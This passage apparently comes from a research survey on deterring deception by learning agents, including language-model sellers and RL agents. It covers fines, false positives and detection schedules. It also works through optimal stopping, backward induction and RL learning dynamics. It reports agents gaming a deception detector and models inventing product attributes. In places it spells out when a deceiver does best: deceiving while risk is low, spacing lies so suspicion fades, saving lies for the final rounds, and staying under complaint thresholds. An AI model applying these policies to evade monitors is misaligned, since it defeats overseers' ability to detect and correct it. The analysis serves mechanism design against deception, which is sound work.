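An agent with memory can partly get around this. If suspicion depends only on the agent's own acts, it can estimate the level of suspicion by counting its deceptions. This becomes harder if the signs of deception vary in strength or if other players also affect suspicion.

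Showing the agent its standing may not be enough either. Yang and colleagues showed each seller its reputation as a star rating, but a falling rating alone barely changed how often the models invented attributes. That rate fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, when a drop in the rating also came with a note saying that the seller's last change had hurt its reputation and sales and that it should not make that change again. Because the note spelled out both the cause of the drop and the remedy, this is weak evidence that the models could have learned the connection on their own.

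### Setting the fine

Suppose a detected deceiver loses its gain and also pays a fine F. In the notation of the break-even rule, deception is then worth (1 − p) × V_S − p × F. This is less than V_H if

F > [(1 − p) × V_S − V_H] / p.

At a detection probability of 0.05, deception earns 95 on average before the fine. The fine must lower that average by more than 85, and the agent pays it only one time in twenty, so it must exceed 1,700. At a detection probability of 0.50, a fine above 80 is enough.

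A rising schedule is therefore weakest against the first deception. If the detection probability starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.10 with each act, deterring the first deception takes a fine 17 times as large as deterring the fifth. A fine between 500 and 1,700 leaves the first deception profitable but not a second one straight afterwards. Raising the initial detection probability from 0.05 to 0.15 cuts the fine needed to deter the first deception from 1,700 to 500.

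Exposure can end the game instead of incurring a fine. If an honest agent earns 10 a round, then to be deterred from its first deception it must stand to lose more than 170 further rounds of honest earnings at a detection probability of 0.05, or more than eight at 0.50.

### What false positives do to honest agents

Detectors also flag honest acts. Let q be the false positive rate, and assume that a flagged honest agent keeps its reward but pays the fine. Honesty is then worth V_H − q × F, and the fine must satisfy

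F > [(1 − p) × V_S − V_H] / (p − q).

The denominator is smaller than before because the fine now also lowers the payoff of honesty. The table gives the minimum fines under the standard payoffs. The last column gives an honest agent's average payoff under the minimum fine for a false positive rate of 0.01.

| Detection probability | Minimum fine, no false positives | Minimum fine, false positive rate 0.01 | Honest payoff per round |
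|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,700 | 2,125 | −11.3 |
| 0.15 | 500 | 536 | 4.6 |
| 0.25 | 260 | 271 | 7.3 |
| 0.35 | 157 | 162 | 8.4 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 102 | 9.0 |
| 0.50 | 80 | 82 | 9.2 |

In the first row, an honest agent earns 10 a round and pays about 21 in mistaken fines, so it loses about 11 a round. If it can leave the game or stay silent for a payoff of zero, it will, and the penalty then eliminates honest activity along with deception. If the agent cannot leave, ending the game when it is exposed no longer punishes it, because that spares it further losses.

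Honest agents will take part only if the fine is below V_H / q, which is 1,000 here. A fine can deter deception and keep honest agents in the game only if

p / (1 − p) > q × V_S / V_H.

With a false positive rate of 0.01, the detection probability must be above 1/11, or about 0.09. At a detection probability of 0.05, no fine can meet both requirements.

One solution is to reduce false positives, for example by checking flagged cases a second time. At a false positive rate of 0.001, the minimum fine at a detection probability of 0.05 is 1,735, and an honest agent keeps on average 8.3 of its 10 per round. The designer could also pay every agent a flat amount each round. This keeps honest agents in the game without changing the comparison between honesty and deception, but somebody has to fund it.

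Yang and colleagues use a deadband, which ignores complaints up to a level slightly above the usual rate of mistaken ones. A flat penalty without a deadband reduced honest sellers' sales by 9%, and adding the deadband removed this loss. The platform can estimate the usual rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints, as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group. However, a perfectly calculating seller can deceive just enough to stay inside the deadband. In the basic setting, the resulting harm was 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose to 0.088 when only 30% of misled buyers complained. Language models told to try this strategy misjudged the limit and invented so much that their reputations collapsed.

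*LLM eBay* (2026) checks whether honest agents would stay in its simulated market, which not all market simulations do. The market is for specialised language models, and 40% of providers misreport what they offer. Under the paper's proposed rules, every provider takes part and none loses money. But the simulation lasts a single round and leaves out deposits, random audits and reputation, so it does not test an exposure penalty.

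### Pittaras's betrayal environment

*A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal* (Pittaras, 2022) describes a game built to detect and punish deception. Each agent can search for food in its own grid but cannot see where the food is. It can see the other agents' grids and sends each of them a message about where to look. All agents act once per round in random order. An agent that finds food receives a reward, and one that does not eat becomes hungrier. The environment shuffles the remaining food among the grids at the start of each round, and the game ends when no food is left.

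This shuffling creates the motive to deceive. If Alice sends Bob to an empty square, the food he missed may appear in her grid in the next round. The game also has a natural penalty, because hunger adds noise to an agent's messages. If Alice starves Bob too often, his directions become unreliable and she has to search blindly. The penalty is delayed and does not depend on Bob noticing anything.

Alice trained by reinforcement learning for 100,000 steps on grids of five squares, while Bob followed a fixed, truthful rule. The environment counted a message as betrayal if the square it most strongly recommended, before any noise from hunger, contained no food. Alice betrayed Bob increasingly often during training and earned more per step than he did. An innocent mistake would also count as betrayal, but inexperience is an unlikely explanation because Alice could see Bob's grid and her betrayals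 increased while her rewards rose.

Pittaras then ran the trained agent for 500 games and recorded 33 features at each of 4,982 steps, including current and total hunger, rewards and messages sent. A small neural network trained on these features predicted which steps were betrayals. Its macro F1 score was 68%, compared with 49% for a baseline that guessed from probabilities. An F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that are flagged, and macro F1 averages the scores for betrayal and honesty.

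A designer needs the true and false positive rates to set a fine, but cannot get them from the score alone. If betrayals and honest acts were equally common and the detector erred equally often on both, a score of 68% would mean a true positive rate of 0.68 and a false positive rate of 0.32. Under the standard payoffs, a fine of about 61 would then deter deception, but honest agents would lose about 10 a round. The detector is clearly better than chance, but it would still be too inaccurate to support a deterrent fine that honest agents could tolerate.

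Pittaras proposes using the detector's estimated probability of betrayal to scale a penalty, either on the reward or in the formula that updates the policy. This would replace the random draw in step 3 with a penalty on every suspicious act. The first attempts penalised the reward, but agents appeared to learn to push the detector's score close to zero. Pittaras suspects that the features do not capture deception precisely enough, and proposes including recent history, collecting more data, using larger detectors and removing features that agents could exploit.

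The environment does not model a counterpart who reacts to betrayal. Bob keeps following Alice's directions however often they fail, and past betrayals make him hungrier but not more suspicious. The detector monitors play from outside the game.

### Exposure by other players in Rescue the General

The counterparts do react in Rescue the General, a game from *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022). In its main scenario, four blue players try to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them working together. One red player tries to find and shoot the general, and one green player collects wood. Only red can see the roles of the players in view. Players communicate only through their actions.

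Red gains 10 points for killing the general and loses 10 if blue completes the rescue. Exposure carries no separate points penalty, but blue players who work out who red is can shoot red, and under the default settings one shot kills. The probability of detection depends on what blue has learned, so it changes during training and the designer cannot set it directly.

Aitchison and colleagues gave some red agents a bonus for misleading others. The bonus is −ln B, where B is the probability that a red player would take the action divided by the average probability across all roles, with the average weighted by the observer's prior beliefs. If an action is half as likely from red as from players overall, B is 0.5 and the bonus is 0.69 before scaling. An action twice as likely from red reduces the reward by the same amount. The bonus is therefore partly a penalty on arousing suspicion, and it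 makes the agents more deceptive. A designer who penalizes suspicion instead of deception risks the same result.

Blue players gave the true role of other players an average probability of 0.62 against red agents trained with the bonus, compared with 0.71 against ordinary red agents. A player who knew only how many players have each role would give 0.66, so the deception left blue worse informed than if it had seen nothing. Red's average score rose modestly, from −8.7 to −7.2. Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive, although the hidden roles gave it a motive. Aitchison and colleagues also built a vote for removing suspected players, which would have made exposure explicit, but turned it off because the agents never learned to use it well.

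Nariani's student project, *Strategic Deception and Detection in Multi-Agent Environments*, studies a similar conflict between reaching a goal and revealing it. The abstract describes an arms race between detection and concealment but gives no numerical results.

### The lack of a benchmark with rising risk

No standard reinforcement learning benchmark appears to have a detection risk that rises with each deception. The closest match in structure is the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, a psychology test in which people pump up a virtual balloon. In the version that *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses, each pump earns 10 points. The balloon bursts with probability 1/128 on the first pump, 1/127 on the second and so on, and a burst wipes out the points earned on that balloon. *CogBench* (2024) gives language models three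 kinds of balloon, with initial burst risks of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/128. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), the model instead chooses the number of pumps in advance.

In the task, the risk of a burst rises with each pump, a burst forfeits the gain, and the risk resets with each new balloon, but there is no other player and no lying. A designer could turn it into a deception game by replacing each pump with a false claim and the burst with exposure.

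Other environments have a counterpart or an audit, but no schedule that raises the detection risk with each deception. *Using deep Q-learning to understand the tax evasion behavior of risk-averse firms* (2018) trains a simulated firm that can evade tax under random audits, penalties and occasional amnesties. In *LH-Deception* (2025), a supervisor agent follows another agent's work over a long series of tasks. The supervisor can become more suspicious over time, but how much depends on its judgement, so the designer cannot fix the risk in advance.

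Among tests of actual lying, KnownLieBench comes closest to building in an exposure penalty. Less trusting customers check more claims. Customers who started with low trust caught 72% of lies by the 11 models that lied most often without instructions to do so, compared with 32% for customers who started with high trust. But the risk of detection rises only after a customer catches or challenges the agent, and an undetected lie slightly lowers it. The agent faces no fine and does not see the level of trust. Its rate of lying stayed near 38% whether the customer started with high, medium or low trust.

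## The best policy when detection risk rises with use

An agent that knows the payoffs, the detection schedule and its own history can work out its best policy without trial and error. With a rising schedule, that policy is usually a stopping rule, under which the agent deceives while the risk is low enough and then stays honest. The stopping point depends on the penalty for exposure, the length of the game and whether suspicion fades.

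### A fine, after which play continues

This example uses the standard payoffs of 100 for undetected deception, −100 for detected deception and 10 for honesty. The first deception has a 0.05 probability of detection, and each deception raises that probability by 0.10 for the next one, whether or not the counterpart detects it. The probability never falls, and the game continues after a detection. A deception with detection probability p earns 100 − 200p on average, which is 90 − 200p more than honesty earns.

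| Deception | Detection probability | Expected payoff | Gain over honesty | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 70 | 60 | 140 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 50 | 40 | 180 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 30 | 20 | 200 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| 6 | 0.55 | −10 | −20 | 180 |

The agent deceives four times, is indifferent about the fifth and then stays honest. It can gain at most 200 from deceiving, however long the game lasts.

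If the detection probability is instead a constant 0.20, every deception gains 50. The first four gain 200 in total, as they do under the rising schedule, and the average risk over those four is the same. But under the constant schedule the agent never has a reason to stop, so over 100 rounds it gains 5,000 from deception, compared with 200 under the rising one. The main effect of escalation is to limit how many deceptions are worth attempting, though it does little to deter the first few.

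The limit disappears if each detection clears the counterpart's suspicion. The agent then deceives in every round, and after each detection it incurs the penalty and starts again at a risk of 0.05. Detections come 4.1 rounds apart on average, so the agent earns about 51 a round indefinitely, five times what it would earn by being honest.

With the schedule in the table, the agent only has to check whether the next deception is worth its risk. This shortcut doesn't always work, but Thomas Ferguson's textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives a condition under which it does. A stopping problem is monotone if, once stopping now looks better than taking exactly one more step, this remains true at every later stage. In a monotone problem with a finite number of stages, the one-step comparison gives the best policy. The proof works backwards from the last stage, where only one step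 remains. If the agent would stop at the next stage anyway, looking one step ahead already counts everything it could gain by continuing.

A rising schedule meets this condition because each deception is less attractive than the one before, but a falling schedule may not meet it. For example, the first deception might carry a risk of 0.50 and every later one a risk of 0.10, perhaps because the counterpart has come to accept the story. Compared with honesty, the first deception loses 10 and each later one gains 70, so an agent that looks one step ahead never starts deceiving, while an agent that looks two steps ahead does.

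### When detection ends the game

Now suppose that a detected deceiver gets −100 and can play no further rounds. Let W be the value of the rest of the game to an agent that is still in it. Honesty is worth 10 + W, and deception is worth

(1 − p) × (100 + W) − 100p.

Deception is better only if

p < 90 / (200 + W).

The numerator is still 90, the amount undetected deception earns over honesty. The denominator is larger than in the break-even rule because the deceiver now risks its future as well. If W is 200, the highest acceptable risk is 0.225. The agent therefore deceives twice, at risks of 0.05 and 0.15, and stops before the third deception, when the risk would be 0.25.

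| Future income W | Honest rounds this represents | Highest acceptable risk | Deceptions before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 4 (indifferent about a fifth) |
| 50 | 5 | 0.36 | 4 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.30 | 3 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.225 | 2 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.04 | 0 |

The table treats W as a fixed amount of honest income. This is exact if the game has no known end and the expected number of remaining rounds stays the same. For example, if the game continues after each round with probability 20/21, it lasts 21 rounds on average, and the expected honest income still to come is always 200. The best policy is then to deceive in the first two rounds and never again.

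A constant risk of 0.20 is also below 0.225, so in the same game an agent facing this schedule deceives in every round until caught. On average, it gets away with 3.4 deceptions and gains 42 over honesty, compared with 1.7 deceptions and a gain of 97 under the rising schedule. It gains less despite more successful deceptions because it faces a substantial risk from the start. A designer would therefore choose the rising schedule here to protect the counterpart, but not to make deception as unprofitable as possible.

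A stopping point can also appear under constant risk if the penalty grows. In the burglar problem, which *Optimal Stopping and Applications* credits to a 1966 paper by Haggstrom, a burglar has the same chance of capture each time and loses all accumulated gains if caught. Let β be the chance of escape and μ the average haul. The burglar should retire once the total reaches

βμ / (1 − β).

With a haul of 100 per burglary and a 0.80 chance of escape, the burglar retires when the total reaches 400, after four successes. A fifth burglary would add 100 with probability 0.80 and lose the 400 with probability 0.20, so its expected gain is zero. If the risk also rose as shown in the first table, the burglar would retire after three successes.

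### Deception near a known end

If the agent knows which round is the last, W shrinks as that round approaches and the acceptable risk climbs back towards 0.45. The agent may also want to save its low-risk deceptions for later, which the simple rule ignores. The exact answer requires backward induction, in which the agent works out the best action in the last round for every possible number of past deceptions, uses the resulting values to find the best action in the round before, and continues back to the first round.

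The next table shows the result when suspicion never fades and detection ends the game. The count of rounds left includes the current one.

| Rounds left | No deceptions so far | One so far | Two so far | Three so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | honest | honest | honest | honest |
| 4 | deceive | honest | honest | honest |
| 3 | deceive | deceive | honest | honest |
| 2 | deceive | deceive | deceive | honest |
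| 1 | deceive | deceive | deceive | deceive |

The agent is honest until four rounds remain and then deceives in each. In a game of 21 rounds, an agent that is always honest earns 210. Deceiving twice at the start and then staying honest earns 310 on average. Saving all four deceptions for the end earns 385. The chance of detection over those four rounds is 61%, but by then the agent has little future income to lose.

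A good record before the end is therefore weak evidence that an agent will stay honest, because the best deceptive policy may produce the same record. The sellers in Lei and colleagues' simulated market likewise planned to exploit the final rounds.

Hiding the end date reduces the agent's gain from deception. The agent gains 175 from deception in the 21-round game and 97 in the game that continues with probability 20/21, although both games have the same average length. The number of successful deceptions falls from 2.8 to 1.7, and they move to the beginning of the game, where a designer may find them easier to spot or may have less time to prepare for them.

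In these examples the agent stays honest early on only to protect its future income. Early behaviour can also set up a later deception by shaping what the opponent expects. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, study opponents whose behaviour depends only on how often the agent has taken each action. The agent can act one way for a while and then switch actions to profit from the opponent's response. Ahmadi and colleagues define the deception bonus as how much more the best such plan earns than the best fixed strategy, which may randomise between actions but keeps the same probabilities throughout.

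Finding the best plan can be very hard. One common type of learner chooses whatever would have worked best against the agent's past actions. Against this learner, even approximating the best deceptive payoff to within a constant factor is provably NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work for every game. The backward induction above is easy only because the agent tracks just two numbers, how many times it has deceived and how many rounds are left.

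### Waiting for suspicion to fade

If suspicion fades, the agent can deceive, wait and deceive again. Suppose each deception adds one unit of suspicion, a fifth of all suspicion then fades before the next round, and each remaining unit adds 0.10 to the base risk of 0.05. A detection costs the usual penalty but does not end the game. If the agent deceives once every k rounds, suspicion just before each deception settles at

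0.8^k / (1 − 0.8^k).

| Rounds from one deception to the next | Detection probability | Gain per deception | Gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 44 | 22 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 59 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 66 | 17 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 70 | 14 |

In the long run, an agent that deceives every round does no better than an honest one. Deceiving every other round gains an average of 22 per round, and no other pattern gains more. A single honest round between deceptions halves the detection risk.

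The one-step comparison fails here because it ignores how each deception raises the risk of detection for later ones. Under constant deception, suspicion climbs towards 4 and the risk approaches 0.45 but never reaches it, so the next deception always looks slightly better than honesty. An agent that follows this comparison keeps deceiving while its gains shrink towards zero.

When suspicion fades more slowly, the best policy leaves longer gaps between deceptions. If 95% of suspicion survives each round, the best regular gap is nine rounds and the gain drops to about 5 a round. Longer-lasting suspicion reduces how often the agent deceives and how much it gains, but does not eliminate deception, because the base risk of 0.05 is far below the break-even level.

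The agent is more cautious when detection ends the game. If its future honest income is worth 200, suspicion must fall below 1.75 before another deception is worth the risk. If the agent also expects to profit from later deceptions, its future is worth more than 200, so it must wait even longer.

### Patience and attitude to risk

When detection ends the game, more patient agents deceive less. An agent with discount factor δ values an endless stream of future honest income at 10δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.90, this is 90 and the agent deceives three times. At δ = 0.99, it is 990 and the agent deceives once. Above about 0.994, the agent never deceives. If the only penalty is an immediate fine, an agent that discounts the future still deceives four times, but it has a reason to do so early.

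Risk aversion has a similar effect. Under the utility functions used earlier, the break-even probability is 0.33 for the risk-averse agent and 0.57 for the risk-seeking one. When detection leads to a fine and play continues, the risk-averse agent stops after three deceptions and the risk-seeking agent after six.

The chance of detection can act like a discount rate. *Applications. Markov Models*, another chapter of Ferguson's textbook, shows that the burglar's problem has the same solution as one in which the burglar is never caught but each delay shrinks the total by the factor β, the chance of escape. A burglar with a 0.80 chance of escape should behave like an investor who discounts the future by 20% per step.

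In the economist Michael Davis's model of crime (*Time and Punishment*, 1988), offending more often brings detection sooner, so offenders discount their income from crime at a rate that depends on how often they offend. Davis shows that catching offenders more often is more likely to deter them than a comparable increase in the penalty, whatever their attitude to risk. In Becker's one-step model, which of the two deterred more depended on that attitude.

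In the running example, suppose the detection risk is constant at 0.20, detection ends the game, and the game otherwise continues with probability 20/21. Deceiving in every round is then worth 252. Raising the detection probability by 10%, to 0.22, lowers this value to 218, while raising the difference between the payoffs for undetected and detected deception by 10%, from 200 to 220, lowers it only to 235. Both changes reduce the average payoff per round from 60 to 56, but a higher detection probability also tends to end the game sooner, so the deceiver loses more of the payoffs from later rounds.

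Davis does not explain why an offender would start, stop or slow down. Harrington (2005) points out in *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority* that detection in Davis's model depends only on the current level of crime and the penalty is fixed, so the best policy is to offend at a constant rate. Behaviour changes over time only if the past affects the risk or the penalty. Harrington cites Engel and Hines's 1999 model of tax evasion, in which the penalty also depends on evasion in the previous period and evasion declines gradually to a steady level.

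### Why cartels raise prices slowly

A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree to charge more than they would if they competed. Its customers are the counterpart, because they pay the higher price believing that the firms are competing. Harrington (2004), in *Cartel pricing dynamics in the presence of an antitrust authority*, studies how a cartel should set its price when customers may become suspicious. The cartel chooses the size of each price change, so it must decide how far to go in each period as well as whether to deceive.

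In the model, the chance of detection depends on how much the price has changed since the previous period. Detection ends the cartel permanently, and each firm then pays a fixed fine plus damages. The damages grow with the overcharge and the length of the conspiracy, although old evidence gradually counts for less.

In the basic numerical case, four firms would charge 20 in competition and a monopolist would charge 50, a gap of 30. The probability of detection in each period is 0.025 plus 16 times the square of the price rise as a share of that gap. Raising the price by 3 in one period adds 0.16 to the risk, while two separate rises of 1.5 add 0.04 each. A rise of 7.5 in one period makes detection certain. The cartel therefore takes 13 periods to raise its price from 20 to 37.

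Harrington's 2005 paper assumes that no member is tempted to undercut the others. It proves that the price then never falls and approaches a long-run level, even though the damages keep growing. Harrington's 2004 paper allows for that temptation and proves that the price still never falls if the only penalty is a fixed fine.

When there are both damages and a temptation to undercut, the price can rise and then partly fall back. In one simulation it climbs from 20 to over 45 in ten periods, then gives up about 10% of the increase. As damages grow, members want to leave before they are caught, and a lower price reduces what they could gain by undercutting the others.

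In Harrington's 2005 model, fixed fines alone can deter a cartel from forming and slow its price rises, but a cartel that forms anyway eventually charges the full monopoly price. As the price settles, the last increases are so small that they add almost no risk of detection. Only a penalty that depends on the price itself keeps the long-run price below the monopoly level. Similarly, in a deception game, a counterpart that reacts only to change can get used to a large lie if the lie grows slowly enough. In the running example, by contrast, every repetition adds to the risk.

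Harrington first tried a model in which detection depended on how high the price was. The best policy was to jump to a high price at once and lower it over time, because damages accumulated and made detection more costly. Real cartels in citric acid, graphite electrodes and bromine instead raised their prices over many periods, and Harrington inferred that customers react mainly to price changes. This evidence is indirect, since a cartel might also start slowly for other reasons, such as its members needing time to trust each other.

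In Harrington's 2004 model, more patient cartels raise prices more slowly because they have more to lose from early detection. They eventually reach a higher price because their members are less tempted to undercut each other. Larger cartels raise prices faster because they start from a lower price and gain more from each increase. Two firms take more than 30 periods to raise the price from 33 to 45, while four firms complete a larger rise in less than half the time.

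Detection risk can even help keep a cartel together. If a cartel breaks up, its price falls sharply, which may arouse suspicion. A member that cheats therefore risks an investigation into past collusion. Harrington proves that antitrust law can, through this effect, lead a cartel to charge more in the long run than it would without the law. The proof assumes that a steady price carries no risk of detection, and that without the law the fear of cheating would have kept the price below the monopoly level.

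The same could happen to any deceiver whose counterpart watches for sudden changes, since returning to honesty is also a sudden change. The stopping rules above leave out this risk because they treat honest acts as safe. Harrington's model also doesn't include cartels that "lie low" for a while and start again, so it does not test the advantage of spacing.

### What escalation saves a regulator

Regulators also use escalation deliberately. The US Environmental Protection Agency places serious or repeat violators of air pollution law in a "high priority" category with more inspections and higher fines. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) fitted a model of industrial plants' decisions to enforcement records and simulated a regulator that treats all violators alike. They estimate that pollution damages would be 164% higher if total fines were unchanged, and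 that keeping damages unchanged would require fines 519% higher.

The savings come from being lenient toward violations that a plant may still correct. In a two-period example from Blundell and colleagues, a plant with one violation may commit another in the next period. A regulator that fines every outstanding violation penalizes the plant before it has had a chance to fix anything. Fining only plants with two outstanding violations gives them much the same reason to fix the first one, with lower total fines.

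Steeper escalation is not always better. In a working paper version of the study, Blundell and colleagues found that raising fines for high-priority violators even faster would have only a small effect on pollution.

These estimates depend on the model of how plants respond, since the agency never stopped escalating. Plants can also return to ordinary scrutiny. The working paper describes a Texas refinery that entered the high-priority category in 2011 after a leak, paid a doubled fine for its next release, and left the category in 2013 after investing in pollution controls. An agent whose counterpart never forgets cannot lower its risk this way, so escalation can discourage its next deception but cannot reward it for making amends.

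## How reinforcement learning finds the balance of gain and risk

The stopping rules in the previous section assume that the agent knows its payoffs and the detection schedule. A reinforcement learning agent starts without this knowledge and has to learn from the gains and penalties it receives. How close it gets to the best policy depends on how often penalties occur, how soon they follow the deception and how large they are.

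### Estimating what deception is worth

A value-learning agent stores an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in situation s. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. In Q-learning, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets it out, the agent corrects the estimate after every action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

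Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount factor, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves.

Suppose it is the last round, so there are no future payoffs to consider, and the standard payoffs apply: 100 for successful deception and −100 if the counterpart notices. The agent currently values deception at 80, and the learning rate η is 0.1. If the deception succeeds, the new estimate is 80 + 0.1 × (100 − 80) = 82. If the counterpart notices, it is 80 + 0.1 × (−100 − 80) = 62, and the agent then needs about six successes to get back to 80. At a detection probability of 0.05, the estimate settles around the true expected payoff of 90, without the agent having to estimate that probability.

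In earlier rounds, the max term adds the value of what comes next, so the agent also learns how much future income it would lose if detection ended the game. If the agent can tell different levels of suspicion apart, it can learn about a rising schedule in the same way, because each deception leads to a situation with more suspicion and a lower value.

Q-learning provably finds the correct values if the agent keeps a separate estimate for every action in every situation, never stops trying any of them, and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace. Agents that estimate values with neural networks have no such guarantee, and their estimates can diverge.

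### Adjusting the chance of deceiving

A policy-gradient agent adjusts the probability of each action directly. Let it deceive with probability π = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is a number that training can change. In the simplest method, known as REINFORCE, the agent compares the reward G that followed its action with a baseline b, such as its usual reward. For a choice between deception and honesty, the updates are

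x ← x + η × (G − b) × (1 − π) after deceiving, and

x ← x − η × (G − b) × π after being honest.

An agent that starts at x = 0 deceives half the time. With a baseline of 50 and a learning rate of 0.01, an undetected deception raises x by 0.01 × 50 × 0.5 = 0.25, which increases the chance of deceiving from 50% to 56%. A detected deception lowers x by 0.75, which reduces the chance to 32%. An honest act earns 10, which is below the baseline, so it also increases the chance of deceiving, from 50% to 55%.

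The average change in x is η × π × (1 − π) times the difference between the expected payoffs of deception and honesty. At a detection probability of 0.05, that difference is 80, and x rises by 0.2 per round on average. Because of the factor π × (1 − π), an agent that almost always or almost never deceives changes slowly. An agent that deceives 1% of the time learns about 25 times more slowly than one that deceives half the time.

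Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, use a policy gradient to train language-model agents on the task reward minus λ × V. V scores the report of a second model that monitors the agent. V is +c if the monitor correctly exposes a deception, 0 if it correctly reports none, and −c if it is wrong. They prove that, if the verifier makes no errors, the agent has no reason to deceive once the expected penalty exceeds what it gains by deceiving an evaluator with a limited view.

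In this formal game, a missed deception also counts as a wrong report, which makes V negative and raises the agent's reward. A monitor that caught fewer than half of all deceptions would therefore encourage deception. Li and colleagues have the monitor learn faster than the agent, so that the monitor stays close to its best response to the agent. On a role-playing benchmark, their method scored 26% better at reducing deception than the strongest alternative.

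### When penalties are too rare to learn from

At a detection probability of 0.05, an agent that deceives 20 times has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of never being detected. In that case, every deception it has tried has returned 100, while the true average is 90. Under the standard payoffs, this difference does not change the agent's choice, because 90 is also far above the payoff of honesty.

The error matters when a designer relies on a rare, heavy penalty. Suppose a detected deceiver ends up with −2,000. Deception then yields −5 on average and honesty yields 10, but an agent that has deceived successfully 20 times in a row has no reason to stop.

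An agent may keep deceiving even after it is detected. Suppose it keeps a plain average of its payoffs from deception and deceives as long as this average is above 10. If the first detection comes within 23 deceptions, the average falls below 10 and the agent stops. There is a 31% chance that the first detection comes later, in which case the earlier gains keep the average above 10 despite the penalty, and the agent continues.

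The table compares four penalties that all give deception an average payoff of −5. The last column shows how many deceptions it takes for the typical error in the observed average to fall to 7.5, half the distance between −5 and honesty's payoff of 10.

| Detection probability | Payoff if detected | Chance of no detection in 20 deceptions | Deceptions needed for a fairly reliable average |
|---|---|---|---|
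| 0.01 | −10,400 | 82% | 19,400 |
| 0.05 | −2,000 | 36% | 3,700 |
| 0.15 | −600 | 4% | 1,100 |
| 0.50 | −110 | below 0.001% | 200 |

In Becker's model, a risk-neutral agent responds to all four penalties in the same way. A learning agent responds differently because it must first discover the penalties, and it needs far less experience to discover frequent, mild ones. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) illustrates the general point with a speeding car that arrives sooner on almost every trip but very occasionally crashes. A learner needs more samples when crashes are rarer, and with limited data it estimates the worst outcomes poorly.

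A designer who controls the simulation can make detection more common during training and correct for the change. *FIRE* (2022) uses this method for server failures in a computing network. It multiplies each Q-learning update by the outcome's true probability divided by its probability in training. If training raises the detection probability from 0.05 to 0.50, a detection gets a weight of 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 and an escape gets 0.95/0.50 = 1.9. The average payoff is still 0.5 × 0.1 × (−2,000) + 0.5 × 1.9 × 100 = −5, but a fairly reliable estimate now takes about 680 deceptions instead of 3,700.

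### When an early penalty stops the search

The opposite error happens when an agent gets caught early. Suppose the standard payoffs apply and the counterpart notices the agent's first deception. The agent's average payoff from deception is now −100, so honesty looks better, and an agent that always picks the better-looking action will never deceive again. At a detection probability of 0.05, one agent in twenty would stay honest for this reason, although the expected payoff from deception is 90.

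Random exploration corrects the mistake slowly. If the agent picks an action at random in 10% of rounds, it deceives about once every 20 rounds. Two undetected deceptions would raise its average for deception to 33, above the 10 from honesty, so it would typically return to deception after about 40 rounds. With 1% exploration, this takes about 400 rounds.

Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. People who underestimate an option stop choosing it and so never discover their mistake, as they would if they had overestimated it and kept choosing it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that choosing the option less often, without stopping entirely, is enough to cause the bias. In its example, a learner samples an option twice from payoffs with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the first two payoffs average above zero, the learner takes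 ten more samples, and otherwise only one. The learners' final averages have a mean of −0.14, and 59% of them are negative.

The bias in Denrell's example grows in proportion to the standard deviation, which suggests that rare, severe penalties increase it. They also increase the opposite error at first, because most agents go undetected in their first few deceptions. These agents keep deceiving and eventually discover the penalty.

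*Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) proves that avoiding an option after bad results can make a learner look risk-averse without being designed that way. The learner picks the action with the best average payoff so far and explores at random less and less often. Given a choice between a certain payoff of 0 and an even chance of 1 or −1, it ends up choosing the certain payoff almost every time. In simulations, this preference lasted a long time even when the risky action was slightly better on average.

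Haupt and Narayanan also prove that two corrections can restore neutrality. One gives more weight to payoffs from actions that the learner was unlikely to choose, and the other adds a bonus to the estimate of any action with little data. The corrections have a drawback for a designer who wants honest agents, because an agent that explores properly will find out when deception has a higher payoff than honesty. For the same reason, further training with more exploration can undo honesty that rests on an early penalty.

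### Late and very large penalties

One-step Q-learning passes information back one step at a time. If the penalty arrives 50 steps after the deception, the first penalty lowers only the value estimate for the step just before it. The agent has to go through the same situations about 50 times before the estimate for the deception begins to fall.

Eligibility traces speed this up. The agent keeps a fading record of its recent actions and corrects its value estimates for all of them whenever a reward or penalty differs from its prediction. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a trace that fades by a further 10% per step, an action five steps back receives 56% of the correction, but one 50 steps back receives only 0.3%.

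REINFORCE avoids the fading by crediting each action with all the rewards that follow it, subject only to ordinary discounting. A penalty for deception therefore also counts against every honest act that came between the two. These errors cancel out over many games, but they make learning slow and erratic. Visible suspicion helps because once the agent has learned that high-suspicion situations have low value, any act that raises suspicion lowers its value estimate immediately, long before a penalty arrives.

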